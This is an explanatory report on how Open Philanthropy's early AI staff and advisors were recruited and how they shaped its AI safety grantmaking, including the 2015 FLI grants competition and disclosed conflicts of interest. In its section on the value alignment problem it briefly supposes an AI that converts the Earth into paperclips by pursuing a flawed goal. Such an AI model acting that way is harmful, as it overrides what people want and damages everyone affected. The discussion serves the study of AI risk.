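# The early AI staff and technical advisors at Open Philanthropy, and how they shaped its judgment of AI safety research

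## The people, their roles and how they were recruited

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco. It advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007 to find charities with proven, measurable results. In September 2011 GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a side project for ideas that did not fit that test, as Karnofsky recounts in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project, which was founded in 2014 according to Wikipedia's *Holden Karnofsky*.

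Open Philanthropy made its first donation towards reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2015, and it exceeded $1 million, according to *Cari Tuna*, a short profile of its president. Its grants across all fields grew from under $20 million in 2015 to over $100 million in 2016, according to its report *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. Between about 2014 and 2018, a small group chose which AI safety research to back. It consisted of five staff members under Karnofsky and four advisors who were researchers in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data). Few other donors could fund a proposal that this group turned down. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post, Karnofsky wrote that he knew of no similarly large private funder focused on the subject apart from Elon Musk, who had by then turned his attention to the new laboratory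 OpenAI.

### The institutions and the problem

Many of the early staff and advisors came from the effective altruism community, a network of people and groups who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Two research institutes linked to that community supplied ideas and, later, staff.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at Oxford University where the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide public. By 2016 it was researching AI safety, AI strategy, biotechnology safety and what it called macrostrategy, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of AI. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to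 mathematical research.

MIRI's central concern was the value alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI system pursue what people actually want. Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI that manages a factory, has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth into paperclips. Open Philanthropy's 2015 cause report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which has the same title as Karnofsky's post, explains that such a machine may understand perfectly well what its makers would have liked, but does harm because it pursues the precise but flawed goal they gave it. Open Philanthropy later coined a broader term, transformative AI, for AI whose effect on the world would equal or exceed that of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and came to judge grants in this area by their relevance to that prospect.

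### How the circle came together

At the start of 2015, only six people gave Open Philanthropy more than half of their working time, according to its *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*. They were Karnofsky and Tuna, who chose causes and oversaw the work, and Alexander Berger, David Roodman, Howie Lempel and Nick Beckstead. Lempel had left Yale Law School to become the first programme officer for global catastrophic risks, according to his Open Philanthropy staff biography. A programme officer investigates and recommends grants in one area. Beckstead, a philosopher with a doctorate from Rutgers, had only just joined from FHI.

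Luke Muehlhauser and Helen Toner are both recorded as GiveWell research analysts. The title is a poor guide to what they did, because the two organisations had not yet separated. Open Philanthropy's plans for 2016 still listed the separation from GiveWell, with its own employees and accounts, as a task to finish. Muehlhauser had been MIRI's executive director, and his work as an analyst extended well beyond AI to the social sciences, animal consciousness and forecasting. According to Wikipedia's *Helen Toner*, the weakest source for anyone in the circle, Toner studied chemical engineering in Melbourne, graduated in 2014 and met effective altruism as a student there. Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* is a better source for her later post at Open Philanthropy. She was a senior research analyst there, and policymakers and grantmakers came to her for advice on AI policy.

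In the first half of 2015 Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at FHI and helped to run a grants competition for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston that was distributing a donation from Musk. Open Philanthropy added money to the competition, and Dewey was one of its main contacts there. Later that year it contracted him to survey the field of AI risk, and by 2016 he was its full-time programme officer for potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy had therefore seen him work on two projects before it hired him, which is a better test than an interview but one open only to people already close to the field. In his 2016 post, Karnofsky cited Dewey's time at FHI and FLI, and a research associateship at MIRI, as evidence that Open Philanthropy was unusually well placed to hear from the people who had thought hardest about the risks.

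The technical advisors were machine learning researchers whom Open Philanthropy consulted on AI grants but did not employ as programme officers. The 2015 cause report named two, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both gone with Karnofsky to a 2013 meeting with MIRI about its strategy. In 2016 there were four. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published that May, Karnofsky described three of them, Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He said they were all fairly junior and conceded that they were not a representative sample of researchers.

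Paul Christiano, the fourth, had already worked with MIRI on some of its research. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) summarises an interview with him for the AI investigation. He thought a funder who cared about safety would probably reduce the risks by entering the field, even if some of the work it funded sped up AI. He also favoured bringing more talented researchers into the field as a whole. This was encouraging advice for Open Philanthropy, which was deciding whether to enter. Christiano would soon be helping it decide what to fund.

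The table lists the posts and their dates. Several starting dates are the latest possible ones, because the person already held the role in the first document that mentions them.

| Person | Previous post (staff) or employer at the time (advisors) | Role | Start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howie Lempel | Yale Law School | Programme officer, global catastrophic risks | Unknown; at work by the start of 2015 | Open Philanthropy, staff page; Open Philanthropy, progress post |
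| Nick Beckstead | Research fellow, FHI | GiveWell research analyst; by 2016 programme officer, scientific research | 2014, probably late in the year | Open Philanthropy, progress post |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director, MIRI | GiveWell research analyst | 2015, month unknown | Open Philanthropy, staff page |
| Helen Toner | Student, University of Melbourne | GiveWell research analyst; later senior research analyst | Unknown; between graduation in 2014 and August 2015 | Wikipedia; Georgetown University |
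| Daniel Dewey | Research fellow, FHI | Contractor, then programme officer for AI risks | Contract in 2015; programme officer by 2016 | Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's account; Open Philanthropy, progress post |
| Dario Amodei | Research scientist, Baidu Silicon Valley AI Lab (2015) | Technical advisor | Unknown; advisor by 2015, in contact by 2013 | Open Philanthropy, cause report |
| Jacob Steinhardt | PhD student in computer science, Stanford (2015) | Technical advisor | Unknown; advisor by 2015, in contact by 2013 | Open Philanthropy, cause report |
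| Chris Olah | Unknown | Technical advisor | Unknown; advisor by May 2016 | Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's post |
| Paul Christiano | PhD student, University of California, Berkeley (May 2015) | Technical advisor | Unknown; advisor by 2016 | Open Philanthropy, interview |

The table lists employers at one point in time. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to an effective altruism audience, Dewey (2017) mentioned technical advisors at OpenAI and DeepMind, two leading AI laboratories, but did not say who worked where.

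### Staff, advisors and grantees

Only the staff could recommend a grant. In 2016 Open Philanthropy supported MIRI despite strong doubts about its research, and explained on the grant's page that "we" referred to the views of Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy had deliberately designed its process, as a general policy, to give key individuals, including himself, major weight in setting strategy and choosing grants. Those individuals did not have to persuade a committee of outsiders once they had decided.

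The advisors had no such power, but the staff probably could not have overruled them on technical matters with much confidence. Lempel had trained in law and Beckstead in philosophy. Karnofsky said Open Philanthropy would not have taken part in the FLI competition if its own nontechnical staff had had to pick the winners. Amodei and Lempel read first-round applications for the competition, and all four advisors helped review MIRI's papers a year later. The advisors also influenced Open Philanthropy's published reasoning. For the 2015 cause report, Amodei reviewed and approved the passage on how governments might misuse AI, including the judgment that such risks might matter as much as loss of control and had received less analysis. He and Steinhardt approved another passage on how research into distant risks could overlap with present-day problems.

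Some of the advice was paid, although Karnofsky's 2016 description of the advisors rather suggests unpaid help from friends. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (August 2015) lists its staff's ties to people who had applied to the FLI competition, including an applicant who was a friend of several staff members and also "a paid scientific advisor". Open Philanthropy did not give the person's name, fee or duties. Such a list is a relationship disclosure, a statement on a grant page of the personal and professional ties between the funder's people and the grantee. Open Philanthropy also used the title "Scientific Advisor" for full-time employees in its science programme, such as Chris Somerville, a professor who came to lead much of that work. A reader of the grant pages therefore could not always tell whether an "advisor" was a friend giving informal advice or someone on the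 payroll.

Christiano and Dewey also held the third position, that of grantee. Christiano led one of the projects funded in the 2015 competition, and by 2016 he was a technical advisor. The competition's grants ran for one to three years, so he may well have held both positions at once. Dewey received support for his own work on AI alignment from May 2021, after leaving the staff, according to Open Philanthropy's *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects* (2022). Beckstead, his former colleague, was the investigator when Open Philanthropy recommended $175,000 for him.

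### Why there were so few people to hire

In 2012 Karnofsky had assumed that a subject as important as the risks of advanced AI must have experts, and that their silence about MIRI meant they had good arguments against it. By early 2015 he had concluded that no such experts existed. He wrote that no academic field could be considered the authority on the subject, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI. Open Philanthropy therefore recruited from FHI or MIRI when it wanted people who already knew the subject.

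Open Philanthropy never described the number of people working on AI safety more exactly than "few people or organizations working on it full-time". The 2015 cause report listed five organisations with an interest in the problem. FHI and MIRI each ran on about $1 million a year, while the other three (FLI, a centre at Cambridge and a Stanford study planned to run for a hundred years) were too new to have a budget figure. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated that another $1.5 million a year would let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. At that rate, the combined budgets of FHI and MIRI would have paid for between five and eight researchers, and FHI also studied other subjects. The real head count was no doubt somewhat different, but it was not in the hundreds.

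Few of these people had a background in mainstream machine learning, as Karnofsky observed in 2016, and most of the organisations had ties to effective altruism. This explains why the staff, who knew the arguments about risk, relied on advisors, most of whom were not employees, for knowledge of the technology. In 2017 Dewey thought that machine learning departments already contained people with the skills for technical alignment research, and that the job was to interest them. But he could find no natural academic home for what he called AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should act as AI advances, and he was unsure where the people for it would come from.

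A shortage of candidates only partly explains why Open Philanthropy recruited people it already knew. About 300 teams applied to the FLI competition, for a total of nearly $100 million, so many researchers were willing to work on AI safety if someone paid them. Open Philanthropy could have hired one of them and taught them the arguments about long-term risk, but it lacked the time. Karnofsky called senior staff time scarcer than money, and Open Philanthropy made few hires in 2016 and named management capacity as its bottleneck for the following year. Someone who already knew the subject, and whom the staff already knew, needed much less of that time. Given that constraint, the preference for familiar people was reasonable, but it also made the circle narrower than the supply of talent required.

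### Four questions about each decision

In 2016, Karnofsky listed among his reservations the risk that Open Philanthropy's thinking was "distorted by being in an 'echo chamber'", with its closest technical advisors and the effective altruism community reinforcing its views. This fault is usually called insularity, which here means relying on judges who share values, ties or employers to the point where outside disagreement cannot change a decision. The last condition matters because friends can give each other excellent advice, and a list of friendships does not show that a grant was a mistake. Four questions help to determine whether a close group of advisors is insular in this sense.

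Whoever chooses a proposal's reviewers can strongly influence the verdict. In the 2015 competition, an expert panel selected the winning proposals. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's own staff commissioned the outside reviewers of MIRI's papers, and the technical advisors who read the same papers were people the staff had long consulted.

Grantees sometimes limited outside review, meaning review by competent readers with no tie to the funder or the grantee. MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep one of MIRI's 2016 results confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

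To its credit, Open Philanthropy often sought criticism and published some of it. But a funder can collect objections and then do what it had planned. Better evidence that dissent could change the result would be a change in the grant's size, a condition on the grant, or a commitment in advance about what would change the funder's mind.

Two of the people who judged Agent Foundations, MIRI's mathematical research agenda on how an ideal reasoning agent should work, may have had an intellectual stake in an alternative. For the 2015 cause report, Amodei and Steinhardt had picked out promising areas of machine learning research, such as systems that learn what people value, systems that know when they are likely to be wrong, and systems whose decisions people can understand. A year later both men were judging Agent Foundations while Open Philanthropy was asking how that agenda compared with other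 research it might support. Christiano's past work with MIRI could have inclined him in MIRI's favor, and Open Philanthropy took it into account when it asked MIRI for papers to review.

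## Whose judgment Holden Karnofsky came to trust, 2012 to 2016

Between 2012 and 2015, Karnofsky reversed his view of who counted as an expert on the risks of AI, a question he had to settle before Open Philanthropy could ask anyone which AI safety research was worth funding. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises the reversal, and a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the full history. He wrote that his move from sceptic to advocate was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take on work on AI risk, and he thought one person's worldview could properly redirect an institution, as it does at a hedge fund or a venture capital firm.

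### Silence as evidence

Karnofsky first heard of the value alignment problem in 2007, from people who later became part of the effective altruism community, including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. Both were working for MIRI (then the Singularity Institute) by 2011. Karnofsky found the idea fascinating but felt unqualified to judge it, so he looked at whether people with relevant expertise endorsed it. Because very few did, he inferred that strong counterarguments existed, though he did not know what they were.

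Karnofsky did not object to these people's values. In a blog post about the institute's annual conference, GiveWell (2010) wrote that their values overlapped strongly with its own, but it declined to call the institute a strong opportunity for donors. At that stage, shared values did not raise Karnofsky's opinion of the institute's competence.

In a February 2011 interview with the institute's staff, Karnofsky said that his own intuitions did not matter much because he knew so little about AI research (GiveWell, 2011). He said that famous people who ought to know better mostly ignored the institute, and that the people he knew who seemed best placed to evaluate its arguments disagreed with them much as he did. He asked for signs of ability that an outsider could check, such as patents, publications and commercial products. The staff replied that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent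 several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had found none.

By 2012 Karnofsky thought he had a good guess at the argument that the silent experts must hold. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, his long post on the forum LessWrong, distinguished two ways in which a powerful AI might work. An agent calculates which action would best achieve its goal and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, who decides what to do with it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver. He thought tools were much safer, and that the institute simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent. He put the probability of disaster above 90% even if the institute built an agent whose goals it believed it had proved safe.

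He also criticised the institute as an organisation. He could find no public endorsement of its specific arguments from its best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In a passage that a LessWrong user reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*, he accused the institute of being too selective in whom it hired and whose feedback it took seriously, because it looked for people who shared its preconceptions. Critics later made much the same complaint about Open Philanthropy.

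Karnofsky named the endorsements that would shift his view and promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. Amodei and Beckstead, both members of his later circle, read a draft of the post, so they were already advising him while he was a sceptic. He warned that the people he thanked did not necessarily agree with it.

### What changed his mind

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet more people who worked professionally on AI and machine learning. According to the longer Open Philanthropy document, he gathered from them that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics or afraid of looking unserious for discussing them. They did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. This was useful evidence against his 2012 theory, but it was secondhand, because it came from friends describing their colleagues' views.

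In January 2014 GiveWell began to investigate more systematically whether researchers had good reasons for their lack of concern or had just not looked into the question. Alexander Berger, a GiveWell staff member, and Steinhardt spoke to the head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University for GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014). They also spoke to the co-author of a leading AI textbook for GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). Russell was hardly neutral, since he sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In April Berger talked to a senior AI researcher at Oregon State University, and GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) records Dietterich's view that the AI community was concerned about the risks advanced AI might pose to society.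 This does not fit easily with Karnofsky's picture of an uninterested field, although Dietterich may have meant broader risks than value alignment. In June Karnofsky wrote that his best guess was that people were not acting, despite a reasonable possibility that action would help.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the same year and was the hardest test of the 2012 theory. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication and thought it made MIRI's case more clearly and carefully than MIRI had. He expected researchers to ignore it or pan it. If they had strong counterarguments, a famous book on the subject was an obvious reason to present them. Instead the book received a great deal of favourable attention, and Russell publicly agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky saw no researcher use his distinction between tools and agents, and his friends reported that many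 of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

His prediction had failed, and he was right to give that weight. The judgment that no strong counterargument had appeared is harder to check, because he and his staff made it themselves. In the 2015 cause report, Open Philanthropy treated an online debate about the book on the website Edge.org as representative of the case against worrying, and found that case "largely unconvincing". It agreed with Russell that many critics had missed the best arguments, for example by attacking the idea of conscious machines driven by negative emotions. It invited readers to study the critics and draw their own conclusions. For a fuller set of objections and replies, it recommended a collection that Muehlhauser had compiled outside his job at GiveWell, but as MIRI's former director he was a party to the dispute.

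GiveWell had paused its inquiry to wait for a conference on AI safety that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Lempel and Steinhardt attended on GiveWell's behalf. Soon afterwards, Open Philanthropy called the conference a major update to its views, because it thought an open letter had made it fairly clear that many people with relevant expertise saw real risks on which useful preparatory research was possible. Karnofsky was later more cautious. He did not take the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, but he thought the conference had disproved his guess that experts were holding back strong objections.

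In its 2015 cause report, Open Philanthropy treated the letter as a reason for concern whether or not the signatories meant to support research on loss of control. If they did, their support was itself a reason for concern. If they did not, Open Philanthropy took their failure to say so as a sign that qualified people were not examining the question. This reasoning looks rigged, but it is not quite circular, since a reasoned public objection from the signatories would presumably have counted the other way. Still, ordinary lack of interest could only strengthen the case. Open Philanthropy based its judgment of the signatories' credentials partly on a conversation with Amodei.

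Karnofsky also changed his mind about the technology, without relying on anyone's endorsement. He learned more about deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. He thought reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both methods also made it very hard to see how a system had reached its answer, whereas his idea of a safe tool had depended on people being able to inspect its reasoning. This is the strongest part of his account because readers can check it without knowing who believed what.

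### From "no experts" to like-minded advisors

In early 2015, Karnofsky concluded that no field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI, because those risks combined technical and social considerations, had no direct bearing on any recognisable near-term problem, and belonged to no particular branch of computer science. In the longer document he went on to explain whom a funder should consult in such a case. The steps of his explanation are listed below, though he did not number them.

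1. No field studies the risks of advanced AI as its own subject, so nobody clearly qualifies as an expert on them.
2. Most researchers who are silent about the risks have not examined them, so their silence is poor evidence that the risks are unreal.
3. Where there are no recognised experts, it is extremely valuable to find someone who has thought about the topic longer and more intensely than oneself, and at least as intelligently and rationally.
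4. This person should have similar underlying values, which saves time at the start and makes for useful critical discussion.
5. For unusual topics that matter greatly for doing good, the effective altruism community is the likeliest place to find such people.
6. A funder with Open Philanthropy's goals should therefore look there for advice, and give more weight to arguments that the relevant people there take seriously.

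No single field covered the whole question, and Karnofsky was probably right that nobody was an authority on all of it. That did not make credentials irrelevant to its technical and social parts. A machine learning researcher can judge whether a training method is likely to produce an agent, and a scholar of arms control can judge whether governments would race to build one. Open Philanthropy accepted this in practice when it relied on Amodei and Steinhardt for technical matters.

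Karnofsky's inference about silence is sound for people who have never considered the question, but weaker for those who briefly considered it and dismissed it as far-fetched. The two groups look the same from the outside, and he relied mostly on his friends' impressions and the reception of one book to tell them apart.

People can think about a topic for a long time without becoming competent in it, so Karnofsky's standard depended mostly on its requirement that the person think at least as intelligently and rationally as oneself. He had to judge for himself, largely from people's arguments, whether someone met that requirement. People who conclude that a risk is negligible also usually stop thinking about it, so those who have thought about it longest will mostly be people who worry about it, and choosing carefully among them does not remove this selection bias.

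Requiring advisors to have similar values is reasonable for some questions. Anyone deciding how much to spend on the far future needs advice from people who agree about why it matters, or who can at least argue from that premise. Other questions do not depend on values, such as whether reinforcement learning tends to produce agents, or whether MIRI's theorems would help anyone build a safe system, which Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers in 2016. On these, a like-minded advisor is no more likely to be right, and may well share the funder's mistaken assumptions. Karnofsky defended the requirement by saying that it saved time and led to useful discussion. Those are good reasons to talk to like-minded people first, but they do not justify giving those people's factual opinions extra weight. Doing so treats agreement on values as a substitute for competence.

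He did offer some evidence that the community's judgment was good. It had raised AI risk early, and other causes that excited its members, such as farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, had done well when Open Philanthropy assessed them for importance, neglectedness and tractability. But he admitted that the importance of AI risk was far from settled, so he could not yet count it as a proven success. People who shared the community's basic goal had designed and carried out the assessments of the other causes.

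Karnofsky had some protection against these dangers. He called the effective altruism community the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group", but said he also valued critics who questioned the whole idea of doing as much good as possible. He objected to many of the community's ideas and to some of its people and organisations. Unlike in 2012, he did not list the evidence that would make him change his mind again.

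### The standard he had set in 2007

Nine years earlier he would have judged such a group of advisors harshly. GiveWell's *True Experts?* (2007) counted people as genuine experts only if they had learned a lot from experience and could demonstrate an ability that came from it. The post contrasted them with an old boys' club, whose members think and act alike, hold power they don't have to keep earning, and develop strange beliefs because they seldom check their beliefs with outsiders. The post was criticizing charitable foundations, which it compared to an investor who buys and sells stocks without ever looking at the results. In a reply to a commenter, the post's author put the chance that foundations were old boys' clubs at about 55%.

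Karnofsky linked to this post in 2016 when he described his early worldview. He had believed that knowledge is spread widely and that the best way to improve an idea is to hear from many people. Nobody could have met the 2007 standard on advanced AI, because nobody had any experience with it, so he had to relax the standard or leave the subject alone.

His reading of history persuaded him to relax it. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had reasoned from simple premises to positions that shocked his contemporaries but look far-sighted now, such as equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. Many scientists had reached correct views by reasoning from sparse facts. Karnofsky considered the objection that people remember the successes and forget the failures, but he did not think this was enough to explain the pattern. But his evidence was a general impression from his reading,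 and he acknowledged that his reasons were "far from conclusive".

Karnofsky's comparison of Open Philanthropy with a hedge fund is less persuasive. A hedge fund soon finds out whether its manager's worldview makes money, whereas a funder of research on risks that may be decades away is like the investor in the 2007 post who never checks a price. Open Philanthropy did share more information than the foundations he had criticised mainly for sharing too little. It published its interviews and reasoning, and he published an account of his own reversal.

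Vassar and Shulman both commented on the 2007 post, mainly to argue about whether doctors are true experts. Vassar also remarked that productive conversation is generally debate between people who basically agree. By 2016 Karnofsky held a milder version of that opinion.

### Friends, a housemate and Carl Shulman

In the longer Open Philanthropy document, Karnofsky acknowledged that his changing social circle had played a part in his change of views, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Beckstead, who had much stronger connections in the effective altruism community, and some of his increased exposure to its members' views had come through Beckstead. His other housemates sympathised with the community's goals but were not closely involved in it. Outside the house he had little social contact with its members, but a fair amount of professional contact, because many GiveWell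 and Open Philanthropy employees belonged to it.

Karnofsky also gave intellectual reasons for his new respect. He had once thought that people in the community relied on thin arguments and on the claim that even a tiny chance of preventing catastrophe justified any donation. After meeting more of them, he found that key staff at MIRI and FHI made little use of that claim and expected to argue for probabilities of at least 1% or 10%. He singled out Shulman, whom he found broadly knowledgeable and as critical of the literature he drew on as GiveWell was. This was high praise, since GiveWell specialised in reading evidence critically. Karnofsky was praising how Shulman reasoned, which he could observe directly, and did not claim that Shulman had a record of correct predictions about AI.

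Outsiders can't measure how much a housemate influences a person's opinions, and "relatively minor" is Karnofsky's own estimate. The dates give it some support, because Beckstead read the draft of the sceptical 2012 post, so Karnofsky already knew him and was still sceptical. Friends probably mattered more as his source of information about the AI field. In 2011 the people he knew told him that MIRI's arguments were weak, and after 2013 they told him that their colleagues had no good answer to the risks. Both times he relied heavily on a few acquaintances to learn what a large profession thought.

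### The advice he received

The published interviews changed along with Karnofsky's view of expertise. In 2014 GiveWell published interviews with Mitchell, Russell and Dietterich, all senior professors. In spring 2015 Karnofsky discussed machine learning with three much younger people, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015). The interview with Christiano followed on 2 May.

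According to the Open Philanthropy summary, Christiano advised that a safety-minded funder should enter the AI field, partly because doing so might push it in a more safety-oriented direction. He had a serious reservation, because he believed that faster progress in AI might leave society less prepared for very advanced systems. He also saw considerations in favour of faster progress, such as the possibility that AI would help with other threats to humanity's survival, and was highly uncertain which side outweighed the other.

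Christiano was the kind of advisor Karnofsky's argument recommended. He had thought about the problem for longer than most people, was candid about his uncertainty, and, like Open Philanthropy, measured success by the effect on existential risk. Because they shared that measure, they didn't have to spend time arguing about whether existential risk was the right thing to worry about. But the central claim, that one new funder could shift the priorities of a whole research field, was a factual claim about how scientists respond to money. Shared values gave Christiano no special insight into that, and a historian of science or an experienced research funder would have been a better person to ask. Open Philanthropy put the idea into practice that summer, when it joined the Future of Life Institute's grants competition.

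## The 2015 Future of Life Institute grants competition

The competition began with a pledge from Elon Musk, who promised the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million in January 2015, soon after the Puerto Rico conference, for research on keeping AI beneficial. He was responding to the same open letter that had changed Open Philanthropy's view of expert opinion. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he said he agreed with the leading researchers who were calling AI safety important.

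FLI called for proposals later that month and offered about $6 million of Musk's money. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for small teams, lasting up to three years, and centre grants of up to about $1.5 million to set up a research centre on AI policy. Research that only made AI more capable was ineligible, and FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI came to greatly exceed its current abilities. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education.

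Applicants sent short proposals by 1 March, and FLI invited the best of them to submit full proposals by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel met in late June to choose the winners. The roughly 300 applicants had asked for a total of $105 million, according to the *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016).

Open Philanthropy worked closely with FLI from the announcement onwards, intending to add money if strong proposals would otherwise go unfunded. According to its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, it also hoped that FLI would let it, as a potential funder, take a larger part in the process than an outsider could.

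### What Amodei's reading changed

After Lempel and Amodei had read the first-round applications, Open Philanthropy concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals if it had only $6 million. Around May, it told FLI that it planned to recommend at least $1 million more. Open Philanthropy must have relied heavily on Amodei to judge the technical proposals.

To help Open Philanthropy decide how much to give, FLI had polled its reviewers and estimated how many of the first-round proposals were of high quality. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and found them strong overall, but with significantly fewer very strong ones than FLI's estimate implied. It noted that FLI had a reason to present the proposals favourably because it was raising money from Open Philanthropy. A funder without its own technical reader would have had to rely on FLI's estimate.

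Amodei also joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round. Ten did, and Open Philanthropy believed, without being certain, that they would not have advanced without his support. Four of the ten won grants and the panel rejected four others. Open Philanthropy's notes did not show whether the other two had reached the final stage.

Open Philanthropy took the four grants as a sign that Amodei's presence had probably been beneficial. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Open Philanthropy gave no success rate for the other finalists to compare with four out of ten. It also did not make clear whether Amodei helped rank the finalists in June. If he did, the panel's approval was not an independent check on his earlier choices.

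Open Philanthropy's representatives attended the June meeting and focused on the proposals whose funding depended on its money. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest. On 1 July FLI announced 37 awards. About eight had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to recommend its grant, although FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other budgets.

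Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the money available. FLI put the total awarded at $7.1 million in its annual report and at $6.5 million in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later summary. The awards itemised in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million.

Part of the grant's value was in helping FLI meet a condition of Musk's gift, rather than in choosing research. FLI had to spend the gift evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, so one-year and two-year projects would have left money unused in the later years. Open Philanthropy's grant could pay for the shorter projects. Lempel also helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects to fit the three-year schedule.

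On the research itself, Open Philanthropy said it was too early for confident expectations about which directions would prove important. It named four that it found particularly promising, "though with low confidence", and gave a winning project as an example of each:

- Transparency, meaning that people can follow a system's reasoning. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University proposed to make robots explain their decisions.
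- Robustness to new situations. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University proposed systems that notice when they face something their designers did not anticipate, and then act cautiously or ask for help.
- Calibrated uncertainty, meaning that a system knows how confident it should be. Stefano Ermon of Stanford proposed methods of reasoning about probabilities that come with guarantees of accuracy.
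- Forecasting. Katja Grace's project AI Impacts, based at MIRI, studied when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow.

It also liked three projects on teaching AI systems what people value, led by Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano. Christiano wanted a system to act as its human operator would have chosen if involved, which might combine the safety of human control with the speed of a machine acting alone.

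Transparency, calibration and learning human values were also among the areas Amodei and Steinhardt had picked out for the 2015 cause report. Open Philanthropy was modest about its foresight, but its tentative preferences were largely those of its advisors.

### The disclosed ties

Open Philanthropy ended its August 2015 grant page with a list of its staff's ties to people involved in the competition. It also mentioned lesser social connections but did not describe them.

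| Type of tie | Open Philanthropy or GiveWell side | Competition side |
|---|---|---|
| Friend and former colleague | Beckstead | Dewey, who helped FLI to run the competition |
| Former employer | Beckstead, once an employee of FHI and still a research associate there | Five applicants with past or present FHI positions |
| Former employer | Muehlhauser, once MIRI's executive director | Two proposals on behalf of MIRI |
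| Shared house | Toner and Ben Hoffman, another research analyst | Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director |
| Trusteeship | Beckstead, a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford | Two proposals on behalf of the centre |
| Paid advisor and friend | Several staff | One applicant, unnamed |
| Donor | GiveWell | One applicant, a long-time donor to GiveWell |

This list of ties was candid. Open Philanthropy later stopped routinely publishing such lists, and a later copy of the page on its website omits this one. Beckstead is the most important person on the list because he took part in decisions about the grant and had three of the ties.

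The list's main gap is that it contains nothing about Amodei's relationships with applicants, because he was an advisor and Open Philanthropy disclosed only the ties of its staff. He may have had none worth mentioning, but he had more direct influence on which proposals survived the first round than anyone whose ties Open Philanthropy did disclose.

There were conflicts of interest on the organisers' side too. FHI, where Dewey still worked, won by far the largest award, $1.5 million for a policy research centre run jointly with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described the money as making FHI the world's largest research institute in its area. Musk was an advisor to the Cambridge centre, as CSER (2015) noted when it welcomed his gift. None of this shows that Dewey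 scored his employer's proposal, since the people who run a competition do not necessarily judge it.

By the time Open Philanthropy evaluated the competition in 2017, Dewey had joined its staff. It relied mainly on the impressions of Dewey and Lempel, the two people who had worked most closely on the process.

### Was there favouritism?

Favouritism here would mean that the reviewers or the funder preferred applicants with ties to them over better applicants without such ties. Open Philanthropy said the panel had judged consistently on quality, "without unduly prioritizing" either mainstream academia or the existing AI safety field. This account is useful because it comes from people who had read the proposals and the panel's written reports, but they had also helped to shape the outcome.

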